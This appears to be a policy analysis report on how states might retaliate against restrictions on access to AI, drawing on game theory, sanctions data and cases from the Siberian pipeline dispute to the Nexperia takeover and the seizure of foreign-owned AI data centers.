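The value of p depends on how much the restricting state relies on the retaliating one. The restricting state will reverse only if the penalty hurts it more than the restriction is worth, and the same formula gives a rough idea of that harm. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold lithography machines that American chip companies cannot get elsewhere. A small country that threatens to buy fewer AI subscriptions would have little effect. Past cases give some evidence, since states have retaliated against only some sanctions and the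 two groups can be compared. But that record leaves out the most powerful threats, because targets give in before anyone has to carry them out.

C is easy to underestimate because a dispute over AI may spread to trade in goods such as steel or car parts. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026) argues that a hegemon's power comes from coordinating threats across separate economic relationships, and the November rule's warning about import restrictions is already a threat of this kind. Voters, however, can push a government to retaliate. The bargaining model in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) gives the defending state a political advantage that grows with the strength of an informal norm against yielding to coercion. Where that norm is strong, doing nothing also carries a political penalty, so a government may retaliate even at a net economic loss.

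Under this rule, if Washington can see that p × V is less than C, it expects no penalty, and a threat made beforehand will not deter it. A state might then want to retaliate at a loss to make its next threat believable, but this makes sense only if there will be another dispute.

### When the same states keep dealing with each other

Suppose two states each supply something the other uses. Each year, both decide whether to keep access open or restrict it. Under the standard payoffs in Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's teaching material, *Discounted Repeated Games*, each state gets 3 if both stay open (R) and 1 if both restrict (P). If only one restricts, it gets 5 (T) and the other gets 0. In a single year, each state does better by restricting, whatever the other does.

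Repetition can change this. Suppose each state stays open as long as the other does and restricts forever after any breach, a strategy known as grim trigger. Let d be the discount factor, the weight a government gives next year's payoff relative to this year's. Staying open forever is worth R/(1 − d). Restricting now brings T once and then P every year, worth T + dP/(1 − d). Staying open is at least as good if

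d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs above, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A state that loses little when both sides restrict, perhaps because it makes most of what it needs, might have a P of 2.5, which raises its threshold to 2/2.5, or 0.8. The discount factor also reflects the chance that the relationship will last. A government that values next year at 95 percent of this year, and sees an 80 percent chance that the arrangement survives that long, has a d of 0.76, so it would stay open at the first threshold and restrict at the second.

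Mutual access therefore depends on the less dependent side. This complicates the advice to diversify, because a country that builds its own supply raises its own P and becomes readier to restrict others. If its partner diversifies too, the country gains less by cutting the partner off, so T falls, which offsets the rise in P. With P at 2.5, a drop in T from 5 to 3.5 brings the threshold back to 0.5. The arrangement may stay about as stable as before if both sides diversify, but it weakens if only one does.

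Punishing forever is extreme, and no government could promise it convincingly. If both states restrict for two years after a breach and then reopen, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.5 to about 0.62, which a patient government could still meet. When P is 2.5, a two-year penalty cannot deter even the most patient government, because the penalty costs it at most 1 and the breach gains it 2.

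People in laboratories behave roughly as the theory predicts. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* had participants play games that might end at random after any round, and found that the prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunism. Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* found that cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience when the threshold ruled it out. Their later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), pooled many such experiments and found cooperation more likely where the theory allows it, but not certain. So a d above the threshold means only that restraint is possible. Unlike the players in these games, governments quarreling over AI also do not know their payoffs.

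### Private owners and uncertain motives

In these models a state has one set of interests and acts on them. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) criticizes hub-based accounts for deriving the target's response from its place in the network and leaving out its internal politics. The gap is especially large for AI because private companies own most of the chips, models and data centers.

Clayton and colleagues address part of this problem in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026). Suppose the United States wants a small European country to stop using equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. If Washington presses firms one at a time, each considers only what it would lose by giving in. But every firm that stops using the equipment makes it less useful to the rest, so the next firm gives in more easily. A government would also consider the loss to the other firms. Malaysian data center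 operators could face the same problem with the November rule. Each may sensibly turn away Chinese customers to keep its supply of Nvidia chips, even if the country would have done better had the operators bargained together.

Domestic companies that profit from a foreign hub can also block retaliation by lobbying to keep using it. Penalties may fall on a firm that already wants what the retaliating state wants. Anthropic opposed the June order, for example, so a European fine might have made it lobby harder, or simply weakened it. The case for retaliating changes again when a foreign company has invested in a data center that it cannot move home.

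Motives are even harder to read, because policies adopted for different reasons may look the same from outside. Aaronson's *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (2025) lists several reasons for restrictive AI policies. Officials may want leverage over another government or local control of data and cloud services, or they may believe that national security requires them to hold a competitor back. Domestic firms may be asking for protection from foreign rivals. A policy can also discriminate against foreigners unintentionally.

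Whether a government sees a restriction as a bargaining move or a security measure matters because p differs so much between the two. Suppose retaliation raises the chance of reversal by 50 points if the restriction is a bargaining move and by 5 points if it is a security measure. A government that thinks bargaining is 30 percent likely has a p of 18.5 points, above the 15 it needs in the earlier example, so it retaliates. If it thinks bargaining is only 15 percent likely, p is just under 12 points and it should not retaliate. A misreading is worse in the repeated game, because a state that mistakes a security measure for a breach begins a punishment that the other side sees as unprovoked.

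If Washington believes a model could help an adversary break into power grids, a European tariff is unlikely to persuade it to lift its control on that model, but officials may be willing to change the control's scope. Suppose retaliation costs $0.6 billion. If full reversal is worth $4 billion and retaliation adds 10 points to the chance of getting it, the expected gain is $0.4 billion, less than the cost. An exemption for allied hospitals and ministries might be worth only $3 billion, but if retaliation adds 30 points to the chance of getting it, the expected gain is $0.9 billion. The European Commission's call for equal treatment in June was closer to the narrower request.

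## How states have answered past sanctions and export controls

AI restrictions are too new to show how often retaliation changes a government's mind, but sanctions and export controls have a much longer record. Most targets of those measures did not retaliate, and those that did rarely got the original measure lifted without giving something in return.

### How often targets retaliate

The main source is the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset, which covers 1,412 episodes between 1945 and 2005, including threats that nobody carried out. In *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, Mertens counts a target as having retaliated if it sanctioned the sender, the state that acted first, within 365 days. Where several states acted together, he pairs the target with each of them. Senders imposed sanctions in 1,158 of the 1,744 pairs in his main sample, and targets retaliated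 73 times, or in about 6 percent of the pairs with sanctions and 4 percent of all pairs.

In Mertens's model, a target is much more likely to retaliate when its economy is large relative to the sender's. The predicted rate is 1 percent when the sender's economy is over a hundred times as large as the target's, and 12 percent when it is less than a third as large. The coefficients of a simpler version imply about 8 percent for economies of equal size, the closest case to a dispute between the United States and the EU or China.

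These figures are for sanctions that no international organization endorsed. With an endorsement, the risk of retaliation stays below 2 percent even when the sender is much smaller than the target. Mertens thinks an endorsement signals to the target that more states might join in and makes the sanctions look more legitimate. In 2015 the World Trade Organization (WTO) authorized Canada and Mexico to impose more than $1 billion in trade sanctions on the United States over its origin-labeling rules, and Washington did not retaliate. No international organization appears to have endorsed the US restrictions on AI.

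Governments often don't say that a sanction is retaliation, so the 365-day rule can count sanctions from an unrelated dispute and miss slow responses. Mertens checked this by following each pair of states for eleven years. In years when unendorsed sanctions were in force, the target was about 3 percentage points more likely than in other years to have sanctions on the sender. Threats that were not carried out had no such effect.

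In a smaller and more recent set of cases, the weaker side did most of the retaliating. *Economic Power in International Trade* covers 45 decisions to restrict trade in goods between 1998 and 2022, nine of them retaliations. Six of the nine targeted the side that had acted first, and in all six the retaliating state would have lost more than its target from a complete break in trade. These six include retaliation by China in 2018 and South Korea in 2019. In the other three, Russia targeted one or two smaller members of the coalition against it, as when it banned fish from Latvia and Estonia in 2015. These results can be consistent with Mertens's finding. Stronger states impose about four-fifths of all sanctions, so weak targets can account for many of the retaliations even if each one seldom retaliates.

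Ostry, Papageorgiou and Wibaux, in *Retaliation Through Temporary Trade Barriers*, used daily data on 25 economies from 1989 to 2019 and found that retaliation often spread across many sectors and that same-sector retaliation was far from the norm. Larger countries retaliated more. A state that loses access to American models may therefore retaliate through something it buys or sells in quantity, which for most states is not AI.

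The tariffs that the United States announced in April 2025 were an unusually broad test of how states respond, because they hit nearly every country at once. Sancho and Angeles (2025) tracked the responses in *How are governments responding to the US Tariffs?* Thirty-six governments were negotiating or asking to by June 19, and 18 had taken measures at home, such as loans to exporters. Eight had threatened to retaliate, but only China, Canada and Hong Kong had done so. A government can appear in more than one of these groups. Hong Kong retaliated by no longer accepting parcels for the United States. One Canadian measure was close to what a state might do over AI. The territory of Yukon ended rebates for Tesla cars and began reviewing its non-essential accounts with Starlink, the American satellite internet service.

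Fear of further American pressure explains some of this restraint, but the Cato Institute's *Why Isn't the World Retaliating against US Tariffs?* argues that many governments could trade more with other countries and wanted to preserve the WTO's rules. FPRI (2026), a US think tank, describes the same shift in Asia, where countries were building up trade with one another rather than pushing back together. Such hedging may have been sensible for each country and still have suited Washington. In *Making America Great Again?*, Ignatenko, Lashkaripour and colleagues (2025) estimated that the tariffs could leave the United States modestly better off in the long run, provided its trading partners did not retaliate.

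### The threats that never had to be carried out

All these counts start from a sanction, or at least a public threat of one, so they miss measures that a government dropped because it expected retaliation. Mertens (2022), in *The Determinants of Retaliation in International Economic Conflict*, suggests that fear of countermeasures probably drove the EU's 2016 decision not to sanction Russia over its intervention in Syria. If fear of Beijing's response did delay US action over Megaspeed, the counts would miss that too.

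Some deterrence happens in public. In 2012 the EU planned to charge airlines for the carbon emissions of international flights. Twenty-six countries, including the United States, China and Russia, threatened to retaliate, and the EU postponed the levy. The threat got the opponents what they wanted, though by the usual measures almost no retaliation took place. The same effect appears faintly in the TIES data, where weaker senders are less likely to carry out sanctions they have threatened.

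Many datasets also miss informal measures, such as sudden health inspections and slow customs clearance, because they rely on official lists. A third of the 45 decisions in *Economic Power in International Trade* were informal. The true rate of retaliation is therefore probably higher than 4 to 6 percent, but nobody knows by how much. These counts also don't show whether retaliation got the original measure lifted, so that evidence has to come from individual cases.

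### Allies: the Siberian pipeline

In December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law to suppress the trade union Solidarity. The Reagan administration blamed Moscow and stopped licensing exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. European governments reportedly had five hours' warning (Nephew 2019, *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy*). European companies were then making turbines and compressors for a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and much of this equipment used American technology. The Congressional Research Service (1982) recorded the argument that Soviet pipeline orders, perhaps worth $10 to 15 billion in the first half of the 1980s, could make the difference between prosperity and recession for some industries.

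The United States at first left foreign companies' existing contracts alone while it asked European governments to impose their own sanctions. They did fairly little, though they cut imports from the Soviet Union by about $150 million. On June 18, 1982, Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies making equipment under American licenses. In August the European Community (1982), the EU's forerunner, formally called on the United States to withdraw the new rules.

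France and Britain ordered companies on their soil to deliver anyway. Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Dallas company, had a contract for 21 compressors built with technology it had licensed from its parent in 1976. Its employees faced civil and criminal penalties if they disobeyed the French order. On August 26 it shipped three compressors to Riga. According to Appleton's *Dresser Industries* (1984), the Commerce Department applied for an order against the company two hours after the ship sailed and got it the same day. The order barred Dresser France from any transaction involving American goods or technical data. Twelve days later the department narrowed it to oil and gas. By early October the department had issued similar orders against companies in Italy, Scotland and West Germany.

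Dresser argued in court that France had forced it to ship. The US government replied that the company had encouraged France to issue the order. If so, the subsidiary was more a business using a government's help to keep its contract than a victim caught between two governments.

Washington lifted the pipeline sanctions on November 13. Four days earlier, according to minutes published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, Secretary of State George Shultz told the National Security Council that the allies had been careful not to discuss the sanctions during talks on trade with the Soviet bloc. The day before the sanctions ended, Reagan (1982) wrote to Margaret Thatcher that he had approved an agreement on that trade, and described the sanctions as a separate decision. Hansard, the record of the British parliament, shows that Thatcher welcomed both the agreement and the end of the sanctions.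 Keeping the two formally separate let Reagan claim an allied agreement and let the Europeans say that they had conceded nothing in return for the reversal. The agreement probably made it much easier for Reagan to back down, and it is hard to say how much the Europeans would have achieved by defiance alone.

The French and British orders stopped the American rule from working on their territory but put no penalty on the United States, so strictly speaking they were not retaliation. France and Britain could do this because the factories were in Europe and the engineers there already knew how to build the machines. The American penalties still hurt, and Thatcher spoke of the "heavy penalties" that John Brown, the Scottish company, was incurring for trying to fulfill existing contracts.

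### Allies: the blocking statute

In 1996 the EU adopted Regulation 2271/96, known as the blocking statute, in response to two US laws. The Helms-Burton Act let Americans sue foreign companies for using property that Cuba had confiscated, and the other law penalized foreign investment in Iranian and Libyan oil and gas. The statute forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex unless the European Commission gives permission. It also bars EU courts from enforcing judgments based on those laws, and lets companies that lose money because of them sue in Europe to recover it.

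The EU also brought a case against the United States at the WTO. The two sides settled in 1998, and Washington promised waivers for European companies. Successive presidents suspended the right to sue under Helms-Burton until 2019. The blocking statute may have helped, but the WTO case put pressure on Washington at the same time.

The EU's blocking statute was much less effective when used alone. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, the EU added them to the statute's list of laws that European companies must not obey. Total, Siemens and Maersk, among others, left Iran or wound down their business there anyway. Large companies had far more to fear from losing American customers and banks than from a European fine. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a company cannot simply end a contract to comply with a listed American law, but that national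 courts must consider whether holding the company to the contract would cost it disproportionately. The statute therefore protects European companies that want to resist American sanctions but has limited power to stop others from complying.

### Rivals: Russian food and Chinese tariffs

In August 2014 Russia banned most meat, fish, dairy products, fruit and vegetables from the EU, the United States and other countries that had sanctioned it over Ukraine. It has kept renewing the ban since. Western sanctions stayed in place and later grew far heavier, so the ban failed if its purpose was to end them.

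Retaliation may not have been the main purpose of Russia's ban on Western food imports. Pospieszna, Skrzypczyńska and Stepień, in *Hitting Two Birds with One Stone*, argue that Moscow also designed the ban to help its own food industry. Moscow economists Natalya Volchkova and Polina Kuznetsova later estimated that it cost Russian consumers about 445 billion rubles a year, or some 3,000 rubles per person, most of which went to domestic producers through higher prices. Retaliating therefore carried little political risk for the government, because the losses were spread thinly over shoppers and the gains went to a few well-connected businesses. A government deciding whether to bar American AI services could face similar incentives if it has local AI companies that want the market.

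China's answers to the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019 followed the US measures closely:

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | 25 percent on $34 billion of imports | 25 percent on $34 billion |
| August 2018 | 25 percent on $16 billion | 25 percent on $16 billion |
| September 2018 | 10 percent on $200 billion | 5 to 10 percent on $60 billion |
| May and June 2019 | Raised the $200 billion group to 25 percent | Raised rates on the $60 billion group to as much as 25 percent |
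| September 2019 | 15 percent on about $110 billion | 5 to 10 percent on part of a $75 billion list |

China matched U.S. tariffs dollar for dollar only twice. It bought about $130 billion of American goods a year and sold the United States more than $500 billion, so it soon had fewer imports left to tax than Washington did. Strict reciprocity works only while both sides have similar amounts of the thing at stake, and few countries have any frontier AI models to withhold.

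The United States and China both hurt themselves in the tariff war that began in 2018. Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found that American importers paid nearly all of the US tariffs imposed that year. Chinese buyers switched from American to Brazilian soybeans, which then sold at a premium. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that retaliatory tariffs, mostly China's, cost American farmers more than $27 billion in lost exports by the end of 2019. But Washington paid farmers about $23 billion in compensation, which relieved much of the political pressure. Under a January 2020 deal, Washington halved one tariff and kept most of the rest, and China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services but did not keep that promise.

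The second round, in 2025, moved much faster. Sancho and Angeles record that China raised its extra duty on American goods from 34 to 84 to 125 percent within a week, then said it would go no higher because nobody in China would buy American goods at that price. On May 12 the two governments announced a truce and China withdrew the last increase. By then China had also restricted exports of rare earths, so the quick truce is weak evidence of what tariffs achieve alone.

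### Building a substitute instead

Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, is the best-known case of hedging against an ally. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) for years. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that after it stopped in 2000, it could still deny the service in a crisis, and that this possibility was enough to drive Europe, Russia and China to build or revive their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. European governments also wanted Galileo for the jobs and technology.

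The EU committed itself to Galileo in 2002, two years after the civilian GPS signal had improved, which suggests that a producer state may not win back trust by restoring access. The Pentagon objected to Galileo, partly because its signals might overlap with military GPS and make it harder to jam one without harming the other. The United States and the EU agreed on a signal plan in 2004, and Galileo began offering services in December 2016. Europe meant Galileo as a hedge rather than a punishment, but it still reduced the United States' power to deny satellite navigation to others.

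Other governments had little need to retaliate against American controls on encryption because substitutes were already available. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and mostly allowed companies to export only versions with short keys. In 1995 a French student used idle computers to break a message protected by one of these 40-bit keys in eight days. Anyone abroad could read the academic papers on encryption or get open-source programs, and foreign companies sold products that their American rivals could not legally match. American software companies lobbied against the controls because they were losing sales, and Washington had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000.

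### What carries over to AI

Allies did not retaliate over the June order, but each target had only a few percent chance of retaliating, so this was the likely outcome whether or not retaliating would have helped. Their restraint should not greatly reassure Washington, because past cases also suggest that allies who stay quiet may start building alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski report the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. As with GPS, this worry is likely to outlast the cut-off.

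Europe took fourteen years to get from the decision on Galileo to its first services, while a ministry that already has the machines can download an open-weight model in a day. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of domestic infrastructure for running such models for government and essential services at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, which many more countries can afford than a satellite system. Open-weight models are also closer to the models they would replace than most people would have expected a few years ago, though the gap depends on the task. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, the open-weight Kimi K3 typically completed a little over half the steps, while the best American models completed nearly nine-tenths.

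The comparison between open-weight models and encryption is weaker than it first looks. A working encryption method stays useful for decades, and a good programmer can implement it from a published paper. An open-weight model soon falls behind, and its successor needs another enormous training run, so a producer state can still withhold newer models. It can also restrict the open-weight models that dependent states use as a hedge. Woodward and Rogoyski write that in July 2026, reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models set off a lobbying fight among American technology companies. They advise dependent states to keep their own lawful copies of the weights and the capacity to run them, since a website that offers a model today may not be allowed to tomorrow.

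The pipeline precedent is hard to repeat because access to AI can be cut off so quickly. France had more than two months between Reagan's extension of the controls and the sailing of the ship, and the compressors were on French soil. Anthropic had to comply with the June order the same evening. If a hosted model runs only in American data centers, France could order the company to keep serving French users but would control none of the machines involved. Similarly, the blocking statute can require a European subsidiary to ignore an American law but cannot make the parent company in California keep the service running. A European government could seize or command the model only if its weights were already running on machines inside that country's borders.

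## Taking control of foreign-owned data centers

Many of the machines that run American AI are in other countries, where the local government can take control of the buildings that house them. A seizure could cost the owner billions of dollars. The government might still not have working AI, because a data center depends on keys, software and new chips that come from abroad.

### How much a host state could reach

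The fullest public estimate of data centers outside the United States is a dataset by Richardson and colleagues. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any sovereign compute projects, such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They used the answers to find news articles, government announcements and industry reports, recorded 26 variables for each project and reviewed the entries by hand. Where the tool found nothing clear, they searched Google and trade databases. The dataset covers 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion.

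They did not count a company as an operator if it only supplied money or hardware.

| Operator's home | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| The host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Another foreign country | 12% | 1% or less | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

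American companies run fewer than one in five data center projects but account for almost half of the investment, so a host country that wanted to hurt them would mostly be targeting its largest sites. Few hosts have much data center capacity of their own to use instead.

The 48 percent figure for American companies' share of investment is uncertain. The share would be 84 percent if they ran all the projects with unknown operators, and it is about 75 percent among projects whose operator the researchers could identify. Many projects had no published value, and some of the planned ones may never open. Public information on Chinese projects is especially scarce. The search terms also favored projects presented as national, so the search may have missed ordinary commercial cloud sites. Data collection stopped in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the current building boom.

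The shares also reflect who operates a site, not who owns it. If an American cloud company rents its building from a Malaysian landlord, a government that seizes the building mainly hurts the landlord. The government would have to take the machines inside to hurt the American company.

### The laws a government can use

A government's mildest option is to withdraw one of the permits an operator needs to build a data center, draw water, connect to the grid or, in some countries, sell cloud services. This can stop the site from operating but doesn't let the government run it.

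Investment screening gives a government power over who owns a business. In November 2022 Britain ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent, to sell at least 86 percent of a chip factory in Wales that it had bought the year before. Screening laws mostly cover purchases, so they are less useful against a company that built its own data center, unless they also cover new projects.

Security-of-supply laws let ministers give orders to a company without taking ownership of it. Under the Dutch Goods Availability Act of 1952, the government can order any person or company to keep goods available in war or "extraordinary circumstances", as Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold?* explains. The act doesn't define those circumstances. It was written for goods, so to use it on a data center, a minister would probably have to argue that computing power is a good.

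Temporary administration goes further. The foreign company keeps legal title to its shares, but a state-appointed manager votes them and can replace the directors and decide which contracts to honor. Germany did this in September 2022 to the German subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft. Only expropriation transfers title. International law generally allows expropriation if the state acts for a public purpose, does not discriminate and pays compensation.

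Most of these powers are poorly suited to retaliation. A government that says it is taking an American data center to punish Washington admits to discrimination and undercuts any claim that it acted for safety or supply. If it cites safety or supply instead, Washington may not see the seizure as a response to its own restriction, and would then have less reason to lift that restriction.

### What the state would hold, and what it would lack

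A government that appoints an administrator to an American-run AI data center could, within hours, control the land, the building, the cooling plant, the grid connection and tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) also lists proprietary software, training data and model weights among the valuable contents of such a site. Operators normally encrypt files of this kind, and the keys may be on a server in the United States, so seizing the site may not let the government read them.

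A model has to be decrypted to run, so the weights of any model in use may be readable in the machines' memory. To copy the weights, the host government would have to arrive without warning, keep the machines running and find someone with the right access before the operator's staff in the United States locked the accounts. Cutting the power would erase the copy in memory. Local engineers might know the passwords, but an American engineer who helped could face prosecution at home.

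The chips in a seized data center would still work. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no "kill switch", and anyone can download its standard drivers. A competent national team could probably erase the machines, reinstall their software and run an open-weight model within weeks or months, a real gain for a country that has just lost access to American models. The team would lose the manufacturer's support and spare parts, and fixes for new security flaws might stop. Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves would be harder to use, because they rely more on software and expertise from inside those companies.

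The seizure would also interrupt service for everyone using the site. Many of these users would be the host's own banks, hospitals and ministries, and others might come from countries with which the host has no quarrel. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the computing power under construction in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years. A Southeast Asian government that took over an American-owned site could therefore end up in a dispute with Beijing as well.

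### Why chips weaken the host's position

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon used the term "obsolescing bargain" to describe how a host government gains power over a foreign investor after the investment is made. A mining company negotiates from strength before it invests, because the government wants its money and expertise. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot move it, and local people learn to run it. The government can then raise taxes, rewrite the contract or take over. Chile nationalized its large American-owned copper mines in 1971.

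The idea fits mines and oil fields best. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin tested it in 1987 on American manufacturers' subsidiaries in developing countries and did not find the same built-in decline in the companies' bargaining position. A factory that needs new technology from its parent company is worth less to a government that seizes it.

An AI data center is partly fixed and partly movable. Brookings warns that host states could gain leverage over the United States that would be hard to undo because the infrastructure is so expensive to move. This applies to the building and the grid connection, but most of the money goes into chips, which age quickly and which the owner can ship elsewhere if a dispute develops slowly.

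A rough example shows how much this matters. Suppose a one-gigawatt site costs $40 billion, of which $12 billion pays for the land, building, power and cooling and $28 billion for chips and the equipment around them. Suppose also that a given sum buys 40 percent more computing power each year, and that 5 percent of the chips fail each year. After a seizure nobody supplies replacements. The cost of buying the site's surviving computing power new, after n years, is then

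28 × (0.95/1.4)^n billion dollars

| Years after seizure | Chips still working | Cost of the same computing power bought new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $28.0 billion |
| 1 | 95% | $19.0 billion |
| 2 | 90% | $12.9 billion |
| 3 | 86% | $8.7 billion |
| 4 | 81% | $5.9 billion |
| 5 | 77% | $4.0 billion |

After three years the equipment has lost more than two-thirds of its value. A copper mine that lost 5 percent of its capacity a year would still have 86 percent of it after three years, though the value of that capacity would depend on the price of copper. The $12 billion of buildings and power equipment would last much longer, but they are of little use for AI without chips.

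The result depends heavily on how fast chips improve. If the same money bought only 20 percent more computing power each year, the equipment would still be worth about $14 billion after three years. A long shortage of new chips would similarly help it hold its value. The host might also buy Chinese chips, though Tan notes that Chinese suppliers currently have very few to export.

Better training methods also help the host. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) cites research that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, which reduces it by a factor of about 23 over three years. Even with 14 percent of its chips broken, a seized site could then train a model in under three weeks that would have taken a year at the time of seizure. This assumes that the host's engineers can learn the new methods, which open publication makes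 easier. A government that wants a decent medical or translation service could therefore use a seized site for years, but it could not keep up with the frontier, where each generation of models needs more computing power than the last.

The owner would lose most from a seizure just after installing new chips, and less every month after that. Each time it replaces the chips, it puts new property within the host government's reach, but it could also choose to stop. A mining company makes most of its investment once, whereas an AI company that wants to stay near the frontier has to decide every few years whether to invest again, and the host government has to keep it willing to do so.

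### Nexperia: the Netherlands and China

The Dutch government's takeover of Nexperia shows what happens when a host state takes control of a technology company whose production depends on the owner's country, although the takeover was not retaliation.

Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and ships more than 110 billion simple chips and other components a year, many of them for cars. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2019. On September 29, 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) explains that the rule applied to it because Wingtech was on that list.

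The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act for the first time since it came into force in 1952. His order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). He could also block or reverse company decisions, though normal production could continue (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). The government accused the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly transferring money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. According to Wolters Kluwer, the timing suggests American pressure may also have played a part.

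China responded four days later, on October 4, by barring Nexperia's Chinese business and its subcontractors from exporting certain components. Bloomberg's *China Puts Export Controls on Nexperia After Dutch Takeover* (2025) called it retaliation. The ban was effective because Nexperia makes components in Europe and sends them to China for finishing, as the German broadcaster DW reported. It caused a chip shortage and a production crisis in the global car industry, according to the law firm CMS.

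China began granting exemptions at the start of November, after promising in a trade deal with the United States to let shipments resume. On November 19 Karremans suspended his order, which had lasted 50 days. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) described the suspension as a "constructive step" after China's show of goodwill.

Wingtech did not get its company back, even though the host state appeared to have been defeated quickly. Some of Nexperia's board members had gone to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes. On October 7 it suspended Zhang and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator. The government says it had no part in this. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept the measures in place. Wingtech's subsidiary still owns the shares, but it has lost the majority of the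 votes while the case lasts (Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*).

The court's administrators say that Wingtech now controls Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries, which have in effect separated from the rest of the company. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace them, and the administrators are looking for investors (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). Wingtech says the administrators proposed that it keep the Chinese businesses and become a minority owner of everything else. The administrators deny planning a split.

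The Netherlands kept the part of the company within its borders, but the move led to a car-chip shortage and more than a year of litigation. The part it kept included European factories, designs and engineers, which could keep a business going. A host that seized an AI data center would get much less. It would also find it far harder to replace what the owner's country withheld. Several Asian countries offer basic chip finishing, but TSMC has almost no rivals in making leading AI chips.

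### Russia's temporary administration

Russia openly presented its takeovers as retaliation. On April 25, 2023, President Putin signed Decree 302, which allows the state to manage the assets of owners from "unfriendly" countries. The decree's stated justification is actual or threatened foreign measures against Russian property, according to the Polish research institute OSW (2023). It immediately covered about 98 percent of the Russian business of the Finnish energy company Fortum and about 84 percent of Unipro, owned by Germany's Uniper.

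Russia's federal property agency took over the owners' powers. According to the Russian law firm ALRUD, the agency pays its costs from the businesses' revenue, and only the president can end the arrangement. Cleary Gottlieb's *Tit for Tat Continues* (2023) notes that the state can also make a company resume contracts that its owners had stopped because of sanctions.

In July 2023 Putin put the Russian businesses of the French food company Danone and the Danish brewer Carlsberg under temporary control, which Fortune (2023) described as the second use of the decree. He lifted control of Danone in March 2024, and Danone then got permission to sell its dairy business to Vamin R (BOE Report). Carlsberg sold its Russian brewer to a local buyer in December 2024. In both cases temporary control ended in a sale that the state strongly influenced.

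Russia then extended the practice beyond its original purpose. Since August 24, 2026, a decree has allowed the authorities to place critical infrastructure under temporary management if its owners fail to protect it adequately, for example against Ukrainian drones (Meduza's *Here's what we know about Putin's decree empowering the Russian state* (2026)). According to Morgan Lewis' *Russia's President Adopts New Decree on Forced Takeover of Businesses* (2026), the decree builds on the 2023 mechanism but affects Russian owners as well as foreign ones. In October, Putin handed the Russian assets of five more Western manufacturers, including the French flooring maker Tarkett and the Belgian hygiene company Ontex, to a little-known firm owned by a former official who had fought in Ukraine (The Moscow Times' *Putin Hands Control of 5 Western Firms to Ukraine War Veteran* (2026)).

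As with the food ban, Western sanctions stayed in place and some Russians gained anyway.

Russia also had unusually little to lose. Western companies were already leaving, so it could hardly frighten away new ones, and power stations, dairies and breweries can run for years with local staff and mostly local supplies. A country such as Malaysia wants foreign companies to keep building data centers and would need their chips to keep any site it seized up to date, so it would lose much more than Russia by retaliating and gain less.

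### How the owner's country can respond

The United States could stop chip shipments to the host country, possibly to every data center there, which would also cut off local companies that had nothing to do with the seizure. It could also put the administrator of the seized data center on the Entity List and threaten foreign firms that serviced the machines. Before any seizure, it could amend its chip export rules to require a license for any change of data center operator.

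The operator's quickest response is to shut the site down remotely by deleting keys and closing accounts, with or without an order from Washington. This protects the weights and the customers' data, and it leaves the government with hardware that it must rebuild from scratch. But the company can do this only once. Afterward it can withhold only parts and support from the site, and its own action has cut off service to its local customers.

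Treaty arbitration is slower. Many investment treaties let a foreign company take a host state to an international tribunal without its home government's help. Wingtech has begun such a case under the China-Netherlands treaty. By May 2026 it was claiming more than $8 billion in damages, about 24 times Nexperia's 2024 profit of $331 million, although lawyers doubted that it would get full compensation (Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*).

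Wolters Kluwer goes through the claims that Wingtech could make:

- Indirect expropriation, which means that the state left the company its title but took away the substance of ownership. Tribunals require a "substantial deprivation" of the investor's rights. The minister's order alone probably fell short, because he had not yet used it to block any major decision.
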